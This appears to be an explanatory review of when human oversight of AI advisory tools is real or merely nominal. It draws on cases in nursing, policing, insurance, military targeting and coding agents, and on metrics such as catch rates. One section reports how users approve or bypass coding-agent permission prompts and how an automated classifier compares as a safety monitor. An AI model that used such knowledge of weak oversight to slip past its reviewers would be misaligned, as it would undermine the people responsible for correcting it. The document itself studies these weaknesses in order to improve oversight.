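# When human oversight of AI advice is nominal: deference, rank, silence and social cues in institutional decisions

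## What separates real oversight from nominal oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when its output would cause harm. Much of this oversight concerns advisory tools, which produce a score, ranking or recommendation for a person to decide on. Examples include a sepsis alarm on a hospital ward and a facial recognition search that returns a possible suspect. The reviewer is the person who must approve the output before anyone acts on it, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. Institutions that use advisory tools rely on reviewers to catch the tools' errors.

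Oversight is real when the reviewer is able, willing and permitted to change the outcome, and does so when the tool is wrong. It is nominal when a reviewer is formally assigned but the review would leave a wrong outcome unchanged. Much of the literature overlooks this difference. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for large language models and found that writers tend to invoke human oversight without specifying who the reviewer is, what evidence they see, or whether they may overrule the system.

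### A sepsis alert in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. She drew blood anyway, as the sepsis protocol required, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, retells the story, which Beebe told to The Wall Street Journal. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system flagged a patient. She said she would have needed a physician's approval to override it and could have faced discipline if she turned out to be wrong.

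The alert was the advisory tool, Beebe was the reviewer, the physician was the superior whose consent she believed she needed, and the patient bore the consequences. UC Davis described the rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. It said a nurse with strong doubts should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

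Beebe disagreed with the recommendation, but her judgment had no effect on what happened to the patient. Even if the hospital's account of its policy is accurate, she acted on the policy as she understood it, and on that understanding her review was nominal. A single negative test doesn't prove that the tool was bad, since any alarm sensitive enough to catch most sepsis will sometimes go off for patients who do not have it.

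### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit account of what such a reviewer may lack. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that four conditions are necessary and sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer can lack any of these even when the procedure looks intact.

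Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that nobody in the workplace takes into account. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains why a signature on a form is poor evidence of causal power. It calls a human contribution a gate if no decision can be made without it, and a switch if the process runs by default but the human can stop or redirect it. A veto window, a period after which an action goes ahead unless someone stops it, is a switch. A required sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, so a person can be causally necessary to every decision without ever changing one.

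Rules that withhold this power exist. National Nurses United, a nurses' union that campaigns on AI in hospitals, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, Becker's Hospital Review reports, 17 percent could override the algorithm, 31 percent could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has a stake in the results, so they are better evidence that such rules exist than of how common they are.

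Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and a second sepsis case shows why that matters. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, whose charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids on an elderly woman because of an AI-generated sepsis alert. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews (2025) instead reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Hart could refuse, but he had to defy a superior to do so, and his refusal protected the patient partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

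Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would prevent it. Its absence is harder to see from outside. In July 2025 a North Dakota judge signed a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, in a bank fraud case that had begun with a facial recognition match. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that Fargo detectives had already submitted their report to the state's attorney's office, so the case passed through several officials between the match and the arrest. Lipps spent more than five months in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her defense produced evidence pointing to her innocence, but they did not rule out new ones.

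The match had come from the neighboring West Fargo police, who had searched with the photo on a fake ID. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's police chief said his detectives had wrongly assumed the search also included surveillance photos of the suspect. The face on a fake ID may not belong to the person carrying it. The detectives could have dropped the lead, but they misunderstood what the tool had compared. The chief also told CNN that investigators had taken further steps independent of AI, while Lipps's lawyers said they had seen no attempt to establish whether she had been in North Dakota.

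The third condition, self-control, requires the overseer to be able to choose any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep and intoxication as obstacles, but their most useful example is boredom. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person cannot stay focused, the oversight fails, even if a qualified person is recorded as being on duty throughout.

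An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to mitigate the risk, with due regard for other interests. Someone who finds the effort too great does not meet this condition, and neither does a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings but whose job is to invite only the candidates who look strongest. In the paper's most extreme example, a racist overseer of a university admissions tool overrides its output whenever it ranks people of color highly. An auditor could easily mistake that person's many overrides for diligence.

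On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent an error is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if their name is on the approval.

The four-condition scheme is a conceptual analysis and has limits as a test. It relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which are deliberately vague because different settings demand different amounts of each condition. It is also hard to tell in advance whether epistemic access is sufficient, since a reviewer may seem well informed until they miss an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both approaches are needed, because only results can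 establish that oversight failed, and the four conditions help to explain why.

### Reviewers who are there for show

An institution may also keep a reviewer for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for effectively automated systems that include people only as a rubber stamp. In one of his cases, border searches, algorithms pick out airline passengers from booking records and social media data, and police officers decide whom to stop. Officers can in theory ignore the result, but Wagner argues that they follow every lead in practice, in part because police forces use the searches to calibrate the system and even a fruitless search yields useful data. His evidence for this is thin, consisting largely of conversations with people who know the field, along with a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that a guard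 has on average 12 seconds to judge whether a traveler is legitimate.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Five are that the reviewer lacks time, qualifications, support, information, or the authority to change the decision. Another is that the reviewer has to adapt to the system rather than the reverse. The remaining sign is that the reviewer is legally liable. Wagner reasons that the more blame an institution assigns to the person at the end of the process, the more likely that person is there to absorb it, though one might expect liability to make a reviewer careful. A nominal reviewer can also serve a legal purpose, since some rules on automated decisions apply only where no human takes part.

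Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, consider the same arrangement from the perspective of the person affected. They ask whether a human has meaningful influence over particular cases in a decision system, and whether a human appears to have it. Some systems appear automatic but rely on hidden workers, which they call faux automation. In nominal oversight, a human appears to have influence but does not. They call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that survive only as ornament, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns an applicant away over a technicality and has no authority to make an exception, although the applicant, seeing a person, thinks a good argument might help.

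That mistaken belief is itself harmful. People appeal to someone who cannot change the decision, and the public loses the chance to debate whether it wants the decision automated, because the decision does not look automated.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

An institution that wants to know whether a reviewer's oversight is real usually starts with the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the tool's recommendation. This rate is easy to collect because no one has to know who was right. For the same reason, it cannot show whether oversight is real. That depends on the catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides.

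Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer mistakenly overrides. Assume that each case has only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. Then:

agreement rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The term *e*(1 − *c*) appears in both formulas because an error that the reviewer lets through counts as an agreement. In this example, a tool gives wrong advice in 5 percent of cases. Reviewer A overrides 80 percent of the wrong advice and 1 percent of the right advice. Reviewer B overrides none of the wrong advice and 5.2 percent of the right advice. Their results over 10,000 cases are below, with those of a reviewer who approves everything included for reference.

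| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong advice (500 cases) | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides of right advice (9,500 cases) | 95 | 494 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 95.05% | 95.06% | 100% |
| Final errors | 195 (1.95%) | 994 (9.94%) | 500 (5%) |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but B ends up with five times as many errors. B also does worse than the reviewer who approves everything, so regular overriding does not show that review is working either. Review improves on this tool only if *ec* exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but also rejects 3 percent of the good advice makes the results slightly worse than they would be without review.

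Researchers use signal detection theory to separate a person's skill at judging whether advice is correct from their general inclination to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the two separately and finds that a stronger inclination to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the human, so high agreement can reflect good judgment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy and agreement figures in studies of AI-assisted decisions do not show whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence users require before they decide.

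The last of Wagner's signs is that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency. But a flawless reviewer of a tool that errs once in 200 cases would also disagree only once in 200 cases. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes the general point that when most outputs pass unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or a ceremonial review. Wagner's sign is more informative when the tool's error rate is known from another source. If the tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the reviewer overrides only 1 percent of cases, the reviewer catches at most 20 percent of the errors, even if every override is correct.

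Measuring the catch rate directly requires cases with known right answers. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors and counting how many the reviewers detect. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against relying on correction rates alone and proposes adding a qualitative reading of individual cases, along with the reasons for each rejection and the time reviewers spent.

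### Three sources of deference

A low catch rate does not explain why reviewers approved wrong recommendations. They may have deferred to the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias approves a wrong recommendation because it seems right. Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse who trains other nurses, told the Journal that newer colleagues often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

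Deference to a superior works differently, because the reviewer may privately disagree with the recommendation. The obstacle is the authority gradient, the difference in rank or standing that affects whether a junior person will challenge a senior one. Hart did speak up, which means voicing a doubt or objection to someone with more power. In many situations, no one gives an explicit order that a reviewer could resist. A group may treat silence as consent, by rule or by assumption. Its members may also infer who ranks highest, or who is most competent, from status cues such as posture, gaze, tone and speaking order.

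The third source is the institution's incentives, which can lead a reviewer to approve an output even without believing the tool or having a superior in the room. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who must file a report after every override and lets an output stand because they have no good explanation to give. Fear of discipline is another such incentive. By her own account, Beebe held back because a rule required a physician's approval and she expected to be penalized if she was wrong, not because she deferred to the tool.

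These problems need different remedies. To counter automation bias, an institution can change when and how the reviewer sees the output, for instance by asking for an independent judgment first. That does little for a nurse who has already reached the right judgment and needs a way to act on it without her superior's consent, or protection when she contradicts that superior. Training Beebe to be more skeptical of sepsis alerts, for example, would have changed nothing for her patient. Where the incentives are at fault, the institution has to make overriding the AI no harder or riskier for the reviewer than approving its advice.

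A single decision can have more than one of these causes, and one cause may lead to another over time. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review warned that colleagues penalized for overriding an AI tool will start to rely on it more. If they are right, reviewers at an institution that punishes overrides will eventually stop looking for errors, and they may not start again even if the penalty is lifted.

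## How often do reviewers overrule the tool, and are they right when they do?

Institutions seldom publish how many of a tool's errors their reviewers catch. Outsiders usually learn only an agreement rate or an average review time, often through an audit, a leak or a lawsuit. Such figures exist for police work, welfare, health insurance, military targeting and software development, and most suggest that reviewers approve nearly all of the tool's output. Child-welfare screeners and judges in the United States overrule their tools far more often, so researchers can study whether overruling them improves decisions.

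### Police and job centers

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Her protection depends on a risk level, which an algorithm calculates from a questionnaire and officers may change. In 2021 Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, decided to examine the system from outside by reverse engineering. It says the Interior Ministry had welcomed its repeated offers, from 2018 onward, of a free internal audit but had not acted on them. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases, and concludes that the decision is in practice left to the algorithm.

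Spanish officials have given about the same figure. They also said that police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which draws on a New York Times investigation. By the ministry's count, 8 percent of women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had a negligible or low score.

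These figures do not show how many errors officers should have caught. Some women with low scores will be attacked even if every score is accurate, because a score only estimates probability. Police also protect women with high scores more closely, which should prevent some of the predicted attacks. More than half of the women in the homicide review had one of the lowest ratings, so an override could have mattered most in those cases. An officer who changes one score in twenty could be finding many such women or none. The 95 percent describes the version before VioGén 2, a revision the ministry introduced in 2025.

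Polish job centers recorded even fewer overrides. From 2014, clerks interviewed unemployed people with a computer questionnaire, and software assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined the help on offer. The clerk could change the profile and remained formally responsible for the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group whose researchers published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* in 2015, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. Its suggested reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because of the legal basis for collecting the data, not the clerks' deference, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

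If the Polish software was wrong in 5 percent of cases, clerks caught at most about 12 percent of its errors. Few people would expect a short questionnaire to be wrong less than 5 percent of the time when predicting who will struggle to find work. The Polish figure is therefore better evidence of nominal oversight than the Spanish one, although neither comes from a test with known answers.

### Reviews that last seconds

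Review time is useful to know alongside the agreement rate because it limits how much a reviewer could have read. The shortest reported time comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks claims against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for a given test or treatment, and flags those that do not match. It does not use a machine-learning model. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors for sign-off.

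In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials, and former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

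Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. He defended the system by saying that it only identified claims the company had a right to deny, and that individual review would cost too much. If he is right that the company could deny those claims, careful review would have changed few outcomes.

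Some evidence counts against that defense. Cigna refused to cover a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One reversal can't establish an error rate, and appeals are a poor way to find one, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to contest a PxDx denial.

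In March 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed, citing the company's own requirement that a doctor assess medical need (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

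In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers also called the 1.2-second review time inaccurate. They said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, but they did not offer another figure. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named plaintiffs remained. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a schedule under which arguments over class certification would run into March 2027. The court has not yet decided how the doctors reviewed claims.

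Israeli intelligence officers used a tool called Lavender to find suspected militants during the Gaza war. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the tool's lists without thoroughly checking why people were listed or the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. Reports of these 20-second reviews rest on testimony instead of company records. One of the six officers who spoke to Abraham did dozens of such reviews a day and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", according to The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*.

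Abraham also reported a misidentification rate of about 10 percent for Lavender, which RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* repeats as a claim. Checking the target's sex would catch few of those errors, because it would stop an attack on a woman the tool had marked but not on a man it had wrongly marked.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They said analysts must examine each target independently. A longer explanation from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, adds that an authorized intelligence officer must approve each target and that an operational commander separately decides whether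 to strike.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts partly agree and differ mainly over what happens after the machine suggests a target. The IDF's reply sets out what its directives require, while Abraham's sources described what they did. An army can require independent examination and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds on it. Figures on how many suggested targets analysts rejected would help settle the question, but the IDF's explanation contains none.

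### AI and the school strike in Minab

Even less is known about human review of US targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. On February 28, the war's opening day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, but that US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. By November, the legal debate had moved on to whether the strike broke international humanitarian law, which *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026)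 examines.

AI's role in the strike is still only alleged. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting system, had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, those officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, although the headline mentions only AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, traces the basic fault to the intelligence record, which the military had not adequately updated after the site changed.

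David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October, when the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that would show only that the strike needed someone's approval. If the tool and the reviewer both relied on the same outdated record, the reviewer could have studied the recommendation at length and still agreed with it. A useful check would have required a newer image or some other source that the tool had not used.

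### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code on a user's behalf, and many ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, so it also ran an experiment to measure how often users catch a planted error.

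A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated alternative, in which a classifier blocks actions it flags as risky. The classifier stopped 89 percent of them.

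| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 percent, so a human reviewer checking commands after the classifier would have added very little in this test. The testers also became less careful over time, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

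Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit if manual review did badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have been less watchful than a developer on a real project. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier or the testers would block safe ones. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, so reviewers could do much better than that and still miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

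Approval figures from ordinary use, such as the 97 percent rate, cover only the prompts that users still see, so they leave out people who have stopped reviewing. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. They may have found a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may have rejected plans to refine their requests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, likewise found that much oversight happens before an agent acts. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed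 the result. But they had difficulty reviewing the code it produced. Some relied on another automated result instead, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, even though tests check only what someone thought to test.

### Reviewers who depart from the score

The strongest field evidence that reviewers can spot a tool's errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for calls to its child-protection hotline. The tool uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will later be removed from home. A call screener, who also has the details of the allegation, recommends whether to send an investigator. At the highest scores, investigation was the default, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

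For a time, the system miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault and were presumably responding to what they knew about the family.

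In that study, a score was "wrong" only if the displayed number differed from the correctly calculated one. A correctly calculated score can also mislead, because a child with a low score may be in danger. The study does not report how often screeners caught errors of that kind, but it shows that they were not simply following the displayed score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later examined four years of screening decisions in Allegheny. The tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. Their effect on predictive accuracy was less clear, so judging the workers on accuracy alone would have missed the reduction in disparity.

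American judges also often depart from risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that made pretrial risk assessment mandatory and set a presumption of release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges frequently overrode the presumption, and that the law's initial effect on their decisions faded as they returned to earlier habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia, where courts used a risk score in sentencing, often gave young defendants more lenient sentences than the score suggested.

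Youth predicts reoffending, so the Virginia tool gave young people higher scores. But many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who departs from the score for that reason may accept its prediction but reject the sentence it implies. Whether the override is an error depends on the purpose of the sentence.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

In a decision with two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

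The share of overrides that must be right changes when one error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a real danger does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm. An override toward caution is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 1/(1 + *k*), while an override toward leniency needs a chance above *k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 9, these thresholds are 10 and 90 percent. A Spanish officer who raises women's risk levels could therefore be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm, provided the extra protection does not take resources from women who need it more.

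In bail decisions, judges' overrides can be compared directly with the algorithm's recommendations, but the comparison is incomplete because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first circulated in 2023, uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the missing outcomes. For 90 percent of the judges, overrides led to no less pretrial misconduct than the algorithm's recommendations would have. Most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

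The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to salient events. Almost every judge in this one court could have reduced misconduct by following the algorithm every time, but a ban on overrides would also have prevented the better judges from improving on it.

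*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reviews several studies with similar results in other professions. Hoffman and colleagues (2018) found that hiring managers often overruled an algorithm because of personal bias rather than useful private knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

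The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when humans alone were more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

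This average combines two opposite failures, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. The experiments predate the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. If the pattern still holds, those improvements make human review more likely to reduce accuracy, because the AI will outperform people on more tasks. Review could lower average accuracy and still catch the rare error that matters most, but Anthropic's experiment is not encouraging on that point.

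Almog's own experiment shows that people sometimes reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. He had 220 online participants classify 50 blurred images. They answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. All knew that a short video call would follow, but half were told that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The review did not affect their pay. Participants who were told about it used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

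Results from child protection are better. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills (2025) in which workers made better decisions about which families to investigate with an algorithm's help. Managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, and training explained that the algorithm had learned only from family background, while the workers also had the details of the call.

These studies suggest that more overriding does not necessarily mean better oversight. A target for overrides would be easy to meet and could make decisions worse, as the overrides of most bail judges did. Raising a low override rate helps only if reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong. The successful reviewers in Allegheny, in the bail court and in Grimon and Mills's study all had relevant information that the tool lacked. But such information is not sufficient. Spanish police officers can also learn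 things from a woman that no questionnaire covers, yet they kept the score 95 percent of the time.

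## Why does a reviewer who is alone with the tool go along with it?

The record may look the same whether a nurse deferred to a physician or to a sepsis alert. To tell how much a superior adds to this deference, researchers need to know how often people follow a tool when nobody senior is present and disagreeing carries no penalty. Results from experiments with real and simulated AI tools vary widely. In the most striking experiment, a random preference built into an AI agent determined most of the choices that professional analysts made. In other studies, people paid little attention to the advice or followed it mainly when it matched a stereotype.

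### Measuring the pull of advice

When a judgment is a number, psychologists measure deference by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a child-welfare screener puts the risk to a child at 20 percent, then sees the tool's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75, so the screener moved three quarters of the way toward the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero.

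Giving the tool's estimate a high weight can be sensible. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate blend gives the tool a weight of *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²), where *s* is the typical size of the reviewer's errors and *t* that of the tool's. A tool whose errors are typically half as large as the reviewer's should therefore get a weight of 0.8. But a reviewer who applies 0.8 to every case also carries 80 percent of the tool's worst errors into the final estimate, so oversight requires the reviewer to lower the weight when the advice is bad.

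Many reviewers can only approve or reject, so they can't move part of the way. For these decisions there is a similar measure, which economists call the persuasion rate. It is the share of would-be disagreements that the advice turned into agreements:

persuasion rate = (agreement with the advice shown − agreement without it) / (1 − agreement without it)

This assumes that the advice never leads anyone to reject the recommended option. It also requires knowing how often people would have chosen that option without the advice. Institutions rarely know this, because their reviewers normally see the recommendation before they decide.

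### Anchoring, search and the cost of disagreeing

A recommendation gives the reviewer a starting point, and people tend to adjust too little from starting points. Tversky and Kahneman described this anchoring effect in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel was plainly arbitrary, yet the median answer was 25 percent when it stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. A reviewer has much better reason to take a tool's output seriously. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, compares an AI agent to the first person to make a proposal in a meeting. The others adjust the proposal or dispute its details, but seldom look for a different solution.

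A reviewer who already has an answer also has less reason to look for evidence, and even less as the tool improves. If a full check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, a reviewer whose tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases spends 200 minutes for each error found. If the tool is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, the reviewer spends 2,000 minutes. Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* revisits, is consistent with this. Recruiters with a better AI tool put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than recruiters with a worse one.

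Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the system did not flag (an error of omission). People make both errors partly because they search less for information themselves.

Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describes a related trade-off among 20 professionals who used an AI agent on a data-science hiring assessment. The professionals who handed most of the work to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to split the task into parts and check the output closely, so they finished less of it and would have ranked lower with an employer who counted completed work.

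A reviewer who finds something odd still has to make a case for overriding the tool, which usually means proposing an alternative and giving reasons for preferring it. Approving requires no argument, and the tool may already have supplied polished reasons for its own answer. Software can add to the extra effort of overriding. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that approval becomes the default if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it.

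### Explanations that feel like verification

Reading a well-written rationale can feel like checking the recommendation. When a large language model writes both, the rationale is weak evidence because the same text-generation process produced it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues made this point in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early account of a field experiment that tested how such rationales affect reviewers.

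The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health challenge and decided which should advance. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the conference version by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, covers 3,002 screening decisions.

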